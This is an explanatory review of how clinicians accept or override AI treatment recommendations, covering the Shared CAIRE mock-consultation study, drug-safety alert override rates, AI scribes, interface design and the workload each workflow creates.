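# Accepting or overriding AI recommendations in shared clinical decisions, and the effect on clinicians' workload

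## What is an accept-or-override workflow, and how is clinicians' workload measured?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. The systems of the 1980s and 1990s applied "if-then" rules drawn from human experts. Many current systems use machine learning, which finds patterns in large sets of patient data, and some recommend a treatment. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a British white paper on how such tools affect the doctors who use them, describes the most common arrangement. The AI recommends a course of action based on electronic data, and the clinician talks with the patient and then either accepts the recommendation or replaces it. This is an accept-or-override workflow. An override is any decision not to follow the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation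 was right.

Health services hope that AI recommendation tools will relieve overstretched staff. Whether they do depends largely on what clinicians still have to do after a recommendation appears.

### One consultation from start to finish

Lawton and colleagues wrote several cases for mock consultations. In one, a lorry driver has diabetes, and the doctor has to decide whether to move him to insulin. In an ordinary clinic, the appointment might go as follows.

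Before the patient arrives, the AI processes his electronic record, including his blood sugar results, current tablets, weight and kidney function, and displays a recommendation to start insulin. The doctor compares the recommendation with the same results and with the guideline she normally uses. Then the patient comes in. He works nights and eats at odd hours. He is also worried about his driving licence, because insulin can push blood sugar too low, which can make a driver confused and dangerous. The doctor explains what insulin would do for him, what else he could try and what he risks by waiting.

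If they settle on insulin, she accepts the recommendation, writes the prescription and arranges for a nurse to teach him to inject. If they settle on a different drug and another blood test in three months, she overrides it. She records the decision in both cases, and after an override she usually wants to record her reason too.

The conversation in the middle of this appointment is shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together using the medical evidence and the patient's values and circumstances. It would take place without any AI, though the AI changes the work around it. The doctor may not have to search through guidelines and old notes, but she has to read and check the AI's recommendation, perhaps explain it to the patient, and respond to it in the record. Checking takes longer when the recommendation is unexpected. One doctor in the mock consultations, surprised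 by the AI's output, told Lawton and colleagues that in real life the case would have needed "a bit of extra time to run through some guidelines".

### What the electronic record leaves out

In Lawton and colleagues' diagrams of this design, the AI receives only electronic data. The clinician has that data and information that nobody has entered in a computer, and learns about the patient's circumstances and thoughts by talking with them. For the lorry driver, the facts the AI lacks include his shifts, his meals and his fear for his job.

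Staff could type some of this in, but one doctor doubted that it would help much. It is much easier to record that a patient is anxious than to record how anxious the patient is or why. In one of the obstetric cases, on whether to advise a caesarean section, another doctor objected that the AI's recommendation did not account for the woman's trauma from her last delivery, which the doctor thought was an important reason for the choice.

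Sometimes a fact missing from the chart changes the medical question. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper from the company Altitude, gives the example of a patient who tells the doctor that he has not been taking his medication. If the lorry driver has been skipping his tablets, his high blood sugar is poor evidence that the tablets have failed, and insulin may be the wrong response to a problem of routine or side effects.

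Facts of this kind come out during the conversation, after the AI has made its calculation. Some overrides would therefore be justified even if the system handled its data perfectly. The timing also means that the clinician cannot shorten the conversation very far without losing information she needs to judge the recommendation.

### Four measures of workload

"Workload" covers several quantities, and a tool can improve one of them and worsen another.

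*Time per case is* the number of minutes a clinician spends on one patient, message or decision. Electronic record systems log when a user opens and closes a note, so researchers can measure part of this time without asking clinicians to report it, but the logs omit work done away from the screen.

*Task load* is how demanding people say a task is. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate the task's mental, physical and time demands and their own effort, frustration and performance.

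*Burnout* is a longer-lasting state of exhaustion and detachment from work. Researchers also measure it by questionnaire, but staffing, rotas and many other factors affect it, so a tool that works well may not reduce it.

*The number of items awaiting review* is the queue: results, messages or AI recommendations that no clinician has yet looked at or signed.

Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages show that time spent and clinicians' reported workload can give different results. In an early pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024) found better scores for task load and emotional exhaustion, but no change in the time clinicians spent reading, writing or replying. Editing a draft may be less tiring than starting from nothing, even when it takes as long. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic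 Communication* (2024), which covered 122 physicians, found that the drafts were associated with longer reading time, unchanged reply time and longer replies. Both projects would have seemed like failures if judged only on time, though a hospital that asked its doctors might well have kept them.

Clinicians' own estimates of time are a poor substitute for logs. *Ambient AI scribes* are programs that draft notes from consulting-room conversations. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most clinicians in the accompanying survey reported saving hours each week outside clinic time. The survey also included infrequent users, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. Burnout symptoms did not change significantly.

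The queue can grow even when each case takes less time. Suppose a doctor has two hours a week to review diabetes medication and spends ten minutes on each patient, which is just enough for the twelve who need review each week. An AI then cuts each review to seven minutes, but it also searches the whole patient list and flags eighteen people a week. The doctor can now review seventeen. Her time per case has fallen by 30%, but she works as long as before, and one more patient is left waiting every week.

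Managers may also fill the time a tool saves with more work. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), a before-and-after study, the proportion of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The same clinicians were also more inclined to agree that they could fit in additional patients in urgent cases. That is good for patients, but the drop in burnout might not last if extra appointments became routine.

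### Drug-safety alerts and the override rate

Hospital clinicians have been accepting and overriding computer advice for more than twenty years, mostly in the form of drug-safety alerts. When a doctor enters a prescription electronically, the software compares it with a drug database and the patient's record, and displays a warning if it detects a problem such as an overdose, a known allergy or a risky combination of drugs. Van der Sijs led the project to introduce such a system at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. She reported in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009) that doctors there complained of too many useless alerts and admitted that they frequently confirmed their orders without reading the alerts.

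Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 publications and reported that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar range of 46.2% to 96.2% in 23 studies. Writers on medical AI still quote these ranges. In the newest estimate, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%. However, clinicians at one hospital in the 2006 review overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose warnings.

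This is partly because many alerts are wrong or badly timed. In two of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false positives. Out-of-date medication lists and inaccurate allergy entries can trigger warnings about dangers that do not exist. Other alerts are correct but appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert about unverified home medicines that fires when a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it.

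Clinicians also override correct alerts for good reasons. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years, or may judge that the benefit outweighs a risk she can monitor. In one primary-care study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of clinicians' overrides of valid alerts. Across the studies Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts, so an average would mean little.

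Reviewers can judge an override appropriate by trusting the clinician's stated reason. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons clinicians give, and Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed that the monitoring took place.

Some overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it in 59.6% of 1,243 firings. Their stated reason was that they would discuss the matter with the patient in 14.4% of firings, and that they would measure the blood pressure again in 22.7%. The software counted these as overrides, although talking to the patient before changing a treatment is part of shared decision-making.

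Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians are so worn down by the number of alerts, or of irrelevant alerts, that they pass over important ones too. In a survey of general practitioners, 22% admitted overriding drug-interaction alerts without checking them, and one hospital's override rate for allergy alerts rose from about half to about three-quarters in five years. These findings are consistent with alert fatigue, but the override rate alone does not demonstrate it.

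In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, as the number of alerts. They argue that fatigued clinicians would be expected to override all types of alert at similarly high rates. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides, which suggests that doctors underestimated the danger or that the alerts presented it badly. Fewer, more specific alerts may help fatigued clinicians, but could hide real dangers from those who misjudge them. To detect fatigue, Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and sustained fall, from a known baseline, in how often clinicians respond appropriately. Newton and colleagues (2026), who studied alert fatigue in hospitals, would add clinicians'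 own reports to such objective measures.

The danger to patients comes mainly from inappropriate overrides. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues cite, reviewers counted 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriately overridden alerts, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriately overridden alerts.

A low override rate does not prove safety either. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical junior clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without examining them, so her agreement reveals almost nothing about their quality. Their other example is a nurse practitioner who overrides a sound recommendation because he has never started that drug on his own. Both examples were invented to make an argument and do not come from trial data, but they illustrate a real problem, which is that counts of accepted and overridden recommendations do not show who was right.

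The alert figures also don't predict how often doctors will override an AI that recommends treatment. A drug alert interrupts a plan the doctor has already made, and in many systems she can dismiss it with a click. An AI recommendation may reach her before she has a plan, so to override it she has to work out an alternative. That takes more effort than dismissing a warning and could make it easier to accept the recommendation than to override it.

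### From decision-maker to reviewer

Biro and Salvador (2025) discuss this reversal of who proposes and who checks in *Understanding the AI Wave*, an issue brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) that gives their own views, not the agency's official position. They describe the provider's role as moving "from decision-maker to AI reviewer", where the clinician reads a diagnosis or letter produced by the AI and accepts, rejects or revises it instead of producing one from scratch. In this role, the clinician is the final check before the AI's output affects the patient.

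The workflow relies on people to review consistently, and the AHRQ brief explains why they may not. People monitor a reliable system less closely over time, so they miss its rare errors. A plausible suggestion makes it harder to think of a less obvious diagnosis, and a suggestion that matches what the doctor already suspected gets less scrutiny. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, is most likely under time pressure or heavy workload, the same conditions that lead hospitals to buy the software. Over time, clinicians may also lose skill at tasks they seldom do unaided. Doctors who review an AI's notes instead of writing their own may recall less about their patients, because people remember what they have written better than what they have only read.

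Autopilots brought a similar change to aviation in the 1970s and 1980s, turning pilots into monitors who step in when something goes wrong. According to AHRQ, early problems included missed warnings, too much trust in the equipment and a loss of manual flying skill, which the industry learned to limit through redesign, training and clear lines of accountability. The comparison is encouraging up to a point, but doctors in shared decisions do something close to negotiating the course with each patient, which pilots don't have to do with passengers.

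According to the brief, clinicians who trust the AI enough to defer to it save the most time and effort but are the least likely to catch its mistakes. Those who distrust it and review every decision in full may use up all the time the AI was supposed to save.

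## How can the work be divided between clinician, AI and patient?

In an accept-or-override workflow, the AI works out its recommendation before anyone asks the patient what they want. Hussain, Iacovides and Lawton (2024), in *Development and Translation of Human-AI Interaction Models into Working Prototypes*, argue that this can make care less patient-centred and the clinician less involved. They worked with clinicians, safety experts and patient representatives to design several alternatives for Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a joint project of the University of York and Bradford Teaching Hospitals.

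Shared CAIRE compared six designs, one of which was an ordinary consultation without AI. For the other five, the team built screens that closely resembled British patient record systems, according to the University of York's *Doctor Says No*. The screens showed outputs the researchers had written beforehand, not those of a working AI. This method, called "Wizard of Oz" prototyping, let them try out an AI that interviews patients without building one.

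The clinician keeps the final decision in all six designs, but they differ in how much has happened by the time she makes it.

| Design | Data the AI uses | Who talks with the patient | What the AI gives the clinician | What she can accept or replace | Expected change in her work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | Clinician | Nothing | Nothing | None: she searches the record and guidelines herself |
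| Recommendation only | Electronic record | Clinician | A recommended action | The recommendation | Less searching, more checking; a new plan to work out after each override |
| Information only | Electronic record | Clinician | Relevant facts, risks and predictions | Nothing | Less looking up; figures to read and interpret |
| Recommendation with information | Electronic record | Clinician | A recommended action plus facts, risks and predictions | The recommendation, as one input to the discussion | Easier checking, but more to read |
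| AI interview with clinician sign-off | Electronic record and the patient's answers | AI, then the clinician if she rejects the decision | The decision that AI and patient agreed, and a transcript | The agreed decision | No consultation if she signs; a transcript to review, and an extra appointment if she rejects |
| AI interview, then full consultation | Electronic record and the patient's answers | AI, then the clinician | Recommendations, predictions and a transcript | The recommendations, as one input to the discussion | Perhaps fewer questions to ask; a transcript to read before every consultation |

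### Designs in which only the clinician talks with the patient

When an AI gives only a recommendation, the clinician and patient have little influence on what it proposes. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, point out that the clinician and patient can use what they know only to accept or reject the recommendation. If they reject it, the clinician goes back to an ordinary consultation, having already spent time on the AI. The clinician may need facts that are not on the screen to accept it responsibly, such as whether the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

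In the information-only design, the AI processes the same record but does not propose a treatment. For the lorry driver with diabetes, it could predict his blood test results and his risk of a heart attack under each option, so that he and the doctor could compare the options. In the obstetric cases, the prototype displayed figures such as the risk of uterine rupture, a tear in the womb. The doctor no longer has to remember or look up these numbers, but she still has to decide what they mean for this patient. Because the AI makes no recommendation, she does not have to justify overriding one.

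Such a tool can display more than risk scores. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built screens for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The screens used eight types of information, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done for similar patients. In their view, a doctor has to evaluate a recommendation before relying on it, as she would a second opinion, but a smaller piece of information is useful as soon as it helps her think. She then has to put the pieces together herself. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in medical emergencies, examines tools that do some of that synthesis for her. A recommendation can reduce her control over the decision, and the idea is that these tools may help her decide without doing so.

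A hospital can also turn an AI's information into a recommendation after buying the software. In their white paper, Lawton and colleagues warn against linking an AI's output directly to a protocol that requires a particular action. If a hospital requires a certain treatment for everyone above a certain risk score, the score is effectively a recommendation.

The fourth design shows a recommendation and the information on the same screen, so the doctor can check one against the other. If she disagrees with the recommendation, she already has some of the information she needs for a different plan. In Shared CAIRE's diagrams, this design has no separate "accept or replace" step. The doctor discusses the recommendation with the patient along with everything else, although she can still decline it.

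Clinicians can do more than accept or replace an AI recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, offered critical care physicians advice in one of three forms: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. The treatments combined different amounts of fluid with different doses of drugs that raise blood pressure, so physicians could keep part of a recommendation and change the rest, and many did. Software that offers only "accept" and "override" would have to record such a decision as an override, even if the advice had helped.

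*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes accepting only parts of a recommendation as "negotiation" and treats it as close to the ideal way of relying on an AI. Negotiation can be tiring, however, because the clinician has to judge how credible each part of the recommendation is. A design that invites partial acceptance may therefore improve decisions without saving the clinician any effort.

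### Designs in which the AI interviews the patient

In the last two designs, the AI talks with the patient before the clinician does. It can ask the lorry driver about his shifts and meals before it recommends anything, so facts missing from the record can influence the recommendation. However, he may not admit to a computer program that he has been skipping his tablets.

Shared CAIRE calls the sign-off version its "efficiency" model. The AI and the patient agree on a decision. The clinician then opens the record, reads the transcript, and either signs off the decision or rejects it and arranges an ordinary consultation. This is asynchronous oversight, meaning that the clinician reviews and authorises the AI's work after its conversation with the patient. The efficiency model is the only one of the six designs in which the patient may never discuss the decision with a doctor, so it could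 save the most clinician time.

The time this design saves depends on how often clinicians reject what the AI and patient have agreed. Suppose reviewing a transcript takes 5 minutes and an ordinary consultation takes 15. If the doctor rejects one decision in five, she spends an average of 5 + (0.2 × 15) = 8 minutes on each patient. If she rejects two in three, the average is 15 minutes and the design saves no time. If she insists on seeing every patient, as all the clinicians who tried this design in the simulations did, she spends 20 minutes on each, 5 more than without the AI. A consultation after a rejection might also be harder than usual, because she has to explain why she rejected a plan the patient had already agreed to.

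In the "quality" model, every patient sees the clinician after the AI interview, so patients have two conversations instead of one. If reading the transcript takes 5 minutes, the clinician saves time only if the consultation shrinks from 15 minutes to less than 10. That may be possible if the AI has already collected the history and the patient's main worries.

In 2024, Lawton and colleagues also sketched a more ambitious version, in which patient, clinician and AI talk together and the AI explains itself as a colleague would in a team meeting. This would keep the clinician fully involved, but it is hard to see how it would save her time, since she would be present throughout.

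### Timing, overrides and unanswered recommendations

Two hospitals could buy the same design and still give their clinicians quite different amounts of work, because several important settings don't depend on who talks with whom.

One choice is whether the clinician forms a view before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried both orders with a customised version of GPT-4. Some clinicians read the AI's possible diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own, while others wrote theirs first. In both cases the AI then produced a combined list, marked where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, commented on each diagnosis and invited questions.

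Writing an answer before seeing the AI's is extra work for clinicians, but it is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first answer one sees. The AI can anchor too. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently, yet in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. Because an AI's second opinion is much less useful if it has already seen the clinician's answer, designers could withhold that answer until the AI has finished its own.

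*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a workflow in which the clinician chooses whether she or the AI gives an assessment first. After receiving the case, the AI pauses and asks whether she would like to share hers. If she declines, it lists possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, recommends up to seven next steps and offers to discuss them.

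A doctor who writes down her answer before seeing the AI's still has to deal with disagreement. She can carry on if the two answers match, but otherwise she has to work out which is right, and she also has a written answer to defend or abandon.

Advice can appear automatically or only on request. In Shared CAIRE's prototypes, the clinician clicked a button in the patient record to see the AI's output, so she could read the notes first and choose when to look at it. A button avoids the interruptions that make drug-safety alerts unpopular, but it doesn't help a doctor who is confident and wrong, because she has no reason to click it. Automatic advice would reach her, along with every doctor who didn't need it. In their white paper, Lawton and colleagues expect AI agents to monitor patients' records and suggest solutions without waiting for a request. These suggestions could give clinicians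 more to review, even if each one were useful.

Some systems also ask for a written reason when a clinician overrides a recommendation. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) call this a "soft stop", a small obstacle such as an extra click or a short justification. A hard stop blocks the action and often leads staff to work around it unsafely. The paper cites earlier work in which brief justifications reduced inappropriate prescribing.

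A doctor who overrides ten AI recommendations a day and takes 30 seconds to type a reason for each spends only five minutes a day on this. The effect on her decisions may matter more. If accepting takes one click but overriding requires a written sentence, a tired doctor has an incentive to accept. Asking for a reason only when the stakes are high would reduce both problems.

In a computer simulation of psychologists reviewing AI diagnoses, Cenacchi and colleagues found that a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. The result partly reflects how the team programmed the simulated psychologists, whose rules turned an override into an acceptance if they favoured the override only weakly. Still, it shows how a step meant to make people think could make them agree with the AI more often.

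The same simulation had a third button, "defer", for cases that remained uncertain. Without this button, a doctor who only wants to postpone a decision has to override the recommendation, as many did with the blood pressure alert for people with kidney disease. Deferral describes the doctor's decision more accurately, but it also puts the case back in the queue. The decision may get lost unless the system records who will return to it and when.

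Finally, a hospital has to decide what happens if no clinician responds to a recommendation. In an accept-or-override workflow, the AI's recommendation has no effect until a clinician acts. This protects the patient from bad advice, but if the advice was good, the lorry driver stays on tablets that are not working. The hospital could let old recommendations expire, which would shorten the queue without helping the patients, or pass them to a colleague, who would need time to review them. It could also let them take effect unless somebody objects. That would clear the queue, but NHS England's guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision.

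A delay after the interview is a particular problem when an AI interviews the patient and a clinician signs off, because the patient may believe the matter is settled. One doctor in the simulations thought this design could work if patients clearly understood that the AI had not made the decision.

### Chat, recommendation screens and voice

How advice is presented affects how much of it clinicians use. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, with 12 US clinicians, half of them trainees. In online sessions of about 90 minutes, the clinicians worked through two difficult hospital cases, based on real records, with help from a chat program. In one case, they had to choose an antibiotic for a patient with transplanted lungs, pneumonia, poor kidney function and a severe penicillin allergy.

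The doctors mostly used the chat program as a reference book, asking it in 86% of encounters for facts such as doses, guidelines or reasons to avoid a drug. They usually gave it plenty of detail about the case, but in 70% of encounters they only scanned the reply for a number, a drug name or a sign that they were on the right track. One doctor said a complete antibiotic plan aloud, asked the program for the dose of one drug in kidney disease, and stopped reading when the dose appeared. The doctor dismissed the reasoning and alternative treatments in the reply.

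Clinicians trusted the program to find facts more than they trusted its judgement. One compared it to "a smart medical student". Several believed it could analyse the case in more depth but kept their questions narrow, partly because they didn't want long answers. The percentages are only a rough guide because they describe at most 24 encounters, two for each of 12 clinicians.

Skimming is a sensible way to look up a dose, but it is riskier when a clinician has to sign off an AI's interview with a patient. The clinician may find a detail that confirms the decision and miss a remark by the patient that should have changed it.

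For part of the session, five of the 12 clinicians had to write a note like one they would send to a specialist and give it to the program, which answered as the specialist. These clinicians read the replies more critically. They checked whether the AI had understood the main problem, and one objected that its first step should have been to give the patient oxygen. But they also had closer instructions than the other seven, so the study cannot show whether the note, the specialist role or the instructions made the difference. Writing the note also adds work, unless the doctor would have written one anyway.

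The researchers then asked clinicians for their reactions to 14 mock-up screens that recommended a treatment. Clinicians liked tables, cards and scores that let them compare all the options at a glance. They also liked diagrams that showed why the AI had ruled out one antibiotic and kept another, which they found easier to follow than the same reasoning in paragraphs. They had little patience for sliders, zooming and hidden layers, even when these offered more detail.

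They also rejected percentages expressing the AI's confidence. "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence," one said. Yet the most popular mock-up gave each antibiotic a numerical score, so they probably objected to numbers that didn't help them choose.

This seems to conflict with Shared CAIRE, where clinicians generally preferred figures without a recommendation. But those figures showed a woman's risk of uterine rupture, which she and her doctor can weigh together, while the figures in Rahdari and colleagues' study showed the AI's confidence in its own answer. The clinicians in that study also had no patient to talk to. They only had to choose a treatment, and a clear recommendation is more convenient for that than for a shared decision.

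None of the clinicians used a voice system during the study, but they discussed the possibility in interviews, and some had used ambient scribes. One liked the idea of talking through a case while the AI wrote everything down. Another had found that a scribe missed parts of the physical examination and sometimes attributed the doctor's words to the patient, which gave the clinician more to check. Some patients had also objected to the recording.

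Spoken advice appealed less to the doctors. A doctor can skim a screen, skip parts of it and look back at the blood results, but she has to listen to a spoken answer in order, possibly while the patient is talking. Rahdari and colleagues suggest using voice to enter information and a screen to compare treatments.

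## What happened when clinicians tried these designs in simulated consultations?

Shared CAIRE tested its six designs with 21 NHS hospital doctors, from specialty trainees with two years' experience to consultants. Each doctor held three mock consultations in a two-hour session, with actors playing the patients, for a total of 63 consultations. The diabetes doctors had to decide whether to move a patient to insulin, and the obstetric doctors whether to advise a caesarean section. According to the University of York, the doctors learned only afterwards that the AI was not real.

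After trying the software on a demonstration patient, each doctor saw a clinic list of three patients, using a different design for each. Researchers interviewed the doctors briefly after every consultation and for longer at the end of the session, and the actors filled in a short survey. Later, 27 other clinicians read transcripts and judged the care. Lawton and colleagues published the results in their white paper.

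### When the AI was right, wrong or too simple

The team wrote recommendations that agreed with clinical guidance in only two of the six cases. Each doctor saw the three cases from their own specialty, one of each kind.

| The AI's recommendation | Diabetes case | Obstetric case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with clear guidance | A lorry driver | A social influencer |
| Conflicted with clear guidance | A pregnant woman with abnormal blood sugar | A woman whose last baby was born very early |
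| Gave one option in an ambiguous case | A patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | A woman whose last birth was traumatic |

The AI recommended a vaginal birth for the woman in the second obstetric case, although she had previously given birth at 26 weeks and had a vertical scar, which one doctor called a well-established reason to avoid a vaginal birth. In the two ambiguous cases, the AI's answers were defensible but oversimplified the patient's situation and left out other reasonable treatments. Lawton and colleagues expect most real disagreements to resemble the ambiguous cases, because an AI will seldom recommend something obviously wrong.

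Scripting the AI let the team observe how doctors handled bad advice without endangering anyone. It also exposed the doctors to flawed recommendations far more often than any system fit for hospital use should.

### Why doctors preferred information

The doctors generally preferred the information-only design. Several said they knew about the risks it displayed but could not remember the numbers. With the numbers on the screen, the doctors could show them to the patient and discuss their meaning. One obstetric doctor with a poor memory for statistics expected this to speed up the clinic considerably, because there would be less need to check guidelines. Another wanted to type in a patient's worry, such as infection after a caesarean, and see the risk.

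A recommendation on its own seemed too certain. One doctor complained that it made the choice "very black and white when it's not a black and white decision". Others objected that it ignored what the patient wanted.

But figures need checking too. Doctors asked where the numbers came from and whether anyone kept them up to date, and some wanted references beside them. One doctor saw no reason to doubt the figures because they were all familiar. Relying on familiarity is quick, but it only works for a doctor who already knows roughly what the figures should be.

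Lawton and colleagues do not report how many doctors preferred each design. Each doctor tried only three of the six, so nobody could compare them all, and only about half the doctors would have used any particular one. One doctor said the most trustworthy version was probably the one with the least information, but that doctor had never tried the information-only design.

The comparison was also biased in favour of information. As Lawton and colleagues describe the cases, the deliberate errors were in the recommendations, which were therefore often poor, while the figures looked right to the doctors who used them. Doctors might have liked a tool less if it had displayed the wrong risk of uterine rupture, or they might have missed the error and liked it just as much.

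It is also hard to separate the effect of a design from the effect of the case. One diabetes doctor said that the recommendation-only design made no difference with the atrial fibrillation patient. The same doctor thought that the AI interview followed by a full consultation could have made the job harder with the pregnant woman, and that the sign-off design had helped with the lorry driver. The designs might explain these differences, but so might the AI's accuracy, because it was wrong about the pregnant woman and right about the driver. There were 36 possible pairings of case and design, so on average fewer than two doctors tried each.

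### Disagreement and self-doubt

Some doctors found the AI reassuring, like having a colleague to ask, but the reassurance disappeared when they disagreed with it. The doctor whose AI recommended a vaginal birth despite the vertical scar kept wondering, "am I barking up the wrong tree?" Another disagreed with the treatment recommended for the pregnant woman with abnormal blood sugar and worried about having missed something. That doctor did not often see such patients, and Lawton and colleagues found that doctors were more uncomfortable when the case was less familiar.

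This kind of self-doubt creates work because the doctor has to go back through the record, look up a guideline or phone a colleague, perhaps only to confirm the original plan. The doctor who wanted extra time to run through guidelines still disagreed with the AI, but felt "exposed" by it and guilty that they might not know enough.

Lawton and colleagues label this last reaction a response to the information-only design, but they also describe it as surprise at a recommendation. If the label is right, removing the recommendation does not always remove the discomfort. The figures alone can favour one treatment so clearly that a doctor who prefers another feels contradicted.

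Correct advice could also be unsettling. One doctor was "bewildered" by the AI's output for the lorry driver, disagreed with it and felt uncertain during the consultation that followed, even though the output matched clinical guidance. Checking guidelines might have been worthwhile here if it had led the doctor to reconsider. A hospital that measured only time would record the same loss whether the AI had corrected a mistake or caused a false alarm.

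These reactions look rather different from what doctors say in surveys. Lawton and colleagues cite an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, in which 54% of all respondents and 58% of those already using AI felt confident about ignoring AI recommendations they disagreed with. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, since a doctor can know she is free to ignore the AI and still find the decision slow and uncomfortable.

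### Algorithmic deference

Lawton and colleagues use the term "algorithmic deference" for following an AI recommendation against one's own judgement, for instance to avoid blame. They present it as a theme of their interviews and cite earlier work in law and medical ethics that raised similar concerns. A doctor who defers still thinks another treatment would be better, unlike a doctor with automation bias.

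Suppose a doctor believes a patient should stay on tablets, and the AI recommends insulin. If the recommendation makes her look again at the blood results and she decides she was wrong, she has taken good advice. If she still thinks tablets are better but prescribes insulin because she doesn't want to defend an override in court, she has deferred. The software would record an acceptance in both cases.

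An earlier theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), explains why this might happen. Bad outcomes attract scrutiny, and a decision that led to one may look worse if it went against a recommendation. The paper adds that people may be more forgiving of a doctor who rejects risky advice than of one who rejects cautious advice. If so, doctors could find it harder to override an AI that recommends too many caesareans than one that recommends too few.

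In the clearest example from the interviews, a diabetes doctor felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin, and would probably have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes without the AI. But the patient was the lorry driver, for whom insulin was the treatment that agreed with guidance. The remark is good evidence that a recommendation can influence a doctor, but not that it led to worse care.

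Lawton and colleagues do not report how often doctors accepted or overrode the AI, whether any acted against their own judgement, or whether they had made up their minds before clicking the button to see its output. Without knowing this last point, it is hard to distinguish deference from anchoring. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. To identify algorithmic deference, researchers would have to ask doctors what they thought was best before and after they saw the recommendation, and compare both answers with what they prescribed.

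### Long transcripts and a sign-off that nobody gave

Some doctors found the transcripts of the AI interviews tiresome. One said the chat was too wordy and that short bullet points were more useful. Another disliked having to search it for facts that the software could have presented better elsewhere.

One doctor doubted that an AI interview would shorten the consultation afterwards, because patients who don't feel heard are less likely to trust their doctor. This doctor expected to repeat whatever the AI had done, and perhaps to pretend not to have read the interview.

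Every doctor who tried the sign-off design chose to bring the patient in. One explained that the AI and the patient seemed to have decided already, while the doctor still needed more information. Lawton and colleagues also think the doctors felt responsible for the outcome. One said a decision would be theirs unless the AI had read the notes, dealt with the patient and decided without any input from them, which is not the case when a doctor has to sign.

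The intended saving therefore disappeared. We don't know how much time the extra reading would take in a real clinic, because the sign-off cases did not involve an actor and nobody seems to have acted out the follow-up appointments. The actors completed surveys for 53 of the 63 consultations, so about ten were probably sign-off cases.

Rejecting many of these decisions was also sensible, since the AI's advice was wrong or too simple in four of the six cases. But at least one doctor brought in the lorry driver, although the AI was right about that case and its output had made the doctor more confident. People new to a system have little reason to trust it with a patient's health. A hospital might build their trust over months by showing them how often the AI's decisions turned out well, but a two-hour session could not test that.

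### What patients and reviewers made of the consultations

In 41 of the 53 consultations that the actors assessed (77%), the doctor did not tell the patient about the AI. Lawton and colleagues report that disclosure was higher for diabetes (28 of 35) than for obstetrics (13 of 18), but those figures add up to 41, so they must be the consultations in which the patient was not told. Doctors therefore mentioned the AI in 7 of 35 diabetes consultations (20%) and 5 of 18 obstetric ones (28%), making disclosure higher for obstetrics.

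The 77% probably overstates how often doctors kept quiet about the AI, because the 53 consultations appear to include some in which no AI was used. In the design with an AI interview and then a full consultation, the team showed the actors the conversation with the AI, but puzzlingly, none reported being aware that the consultation had involved AI. Most of the actors who had not been told did not mind, but a minority would have liked to know so that they could ask questions.

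The outside reviewers were fairly satisfied with the care. In their 81 reviews, they agreed with the outcome 73% of the time and thought their colleagues would agree 81% of the time. They most often criticized unsuitable treatment plans and unclear goals for the patient.

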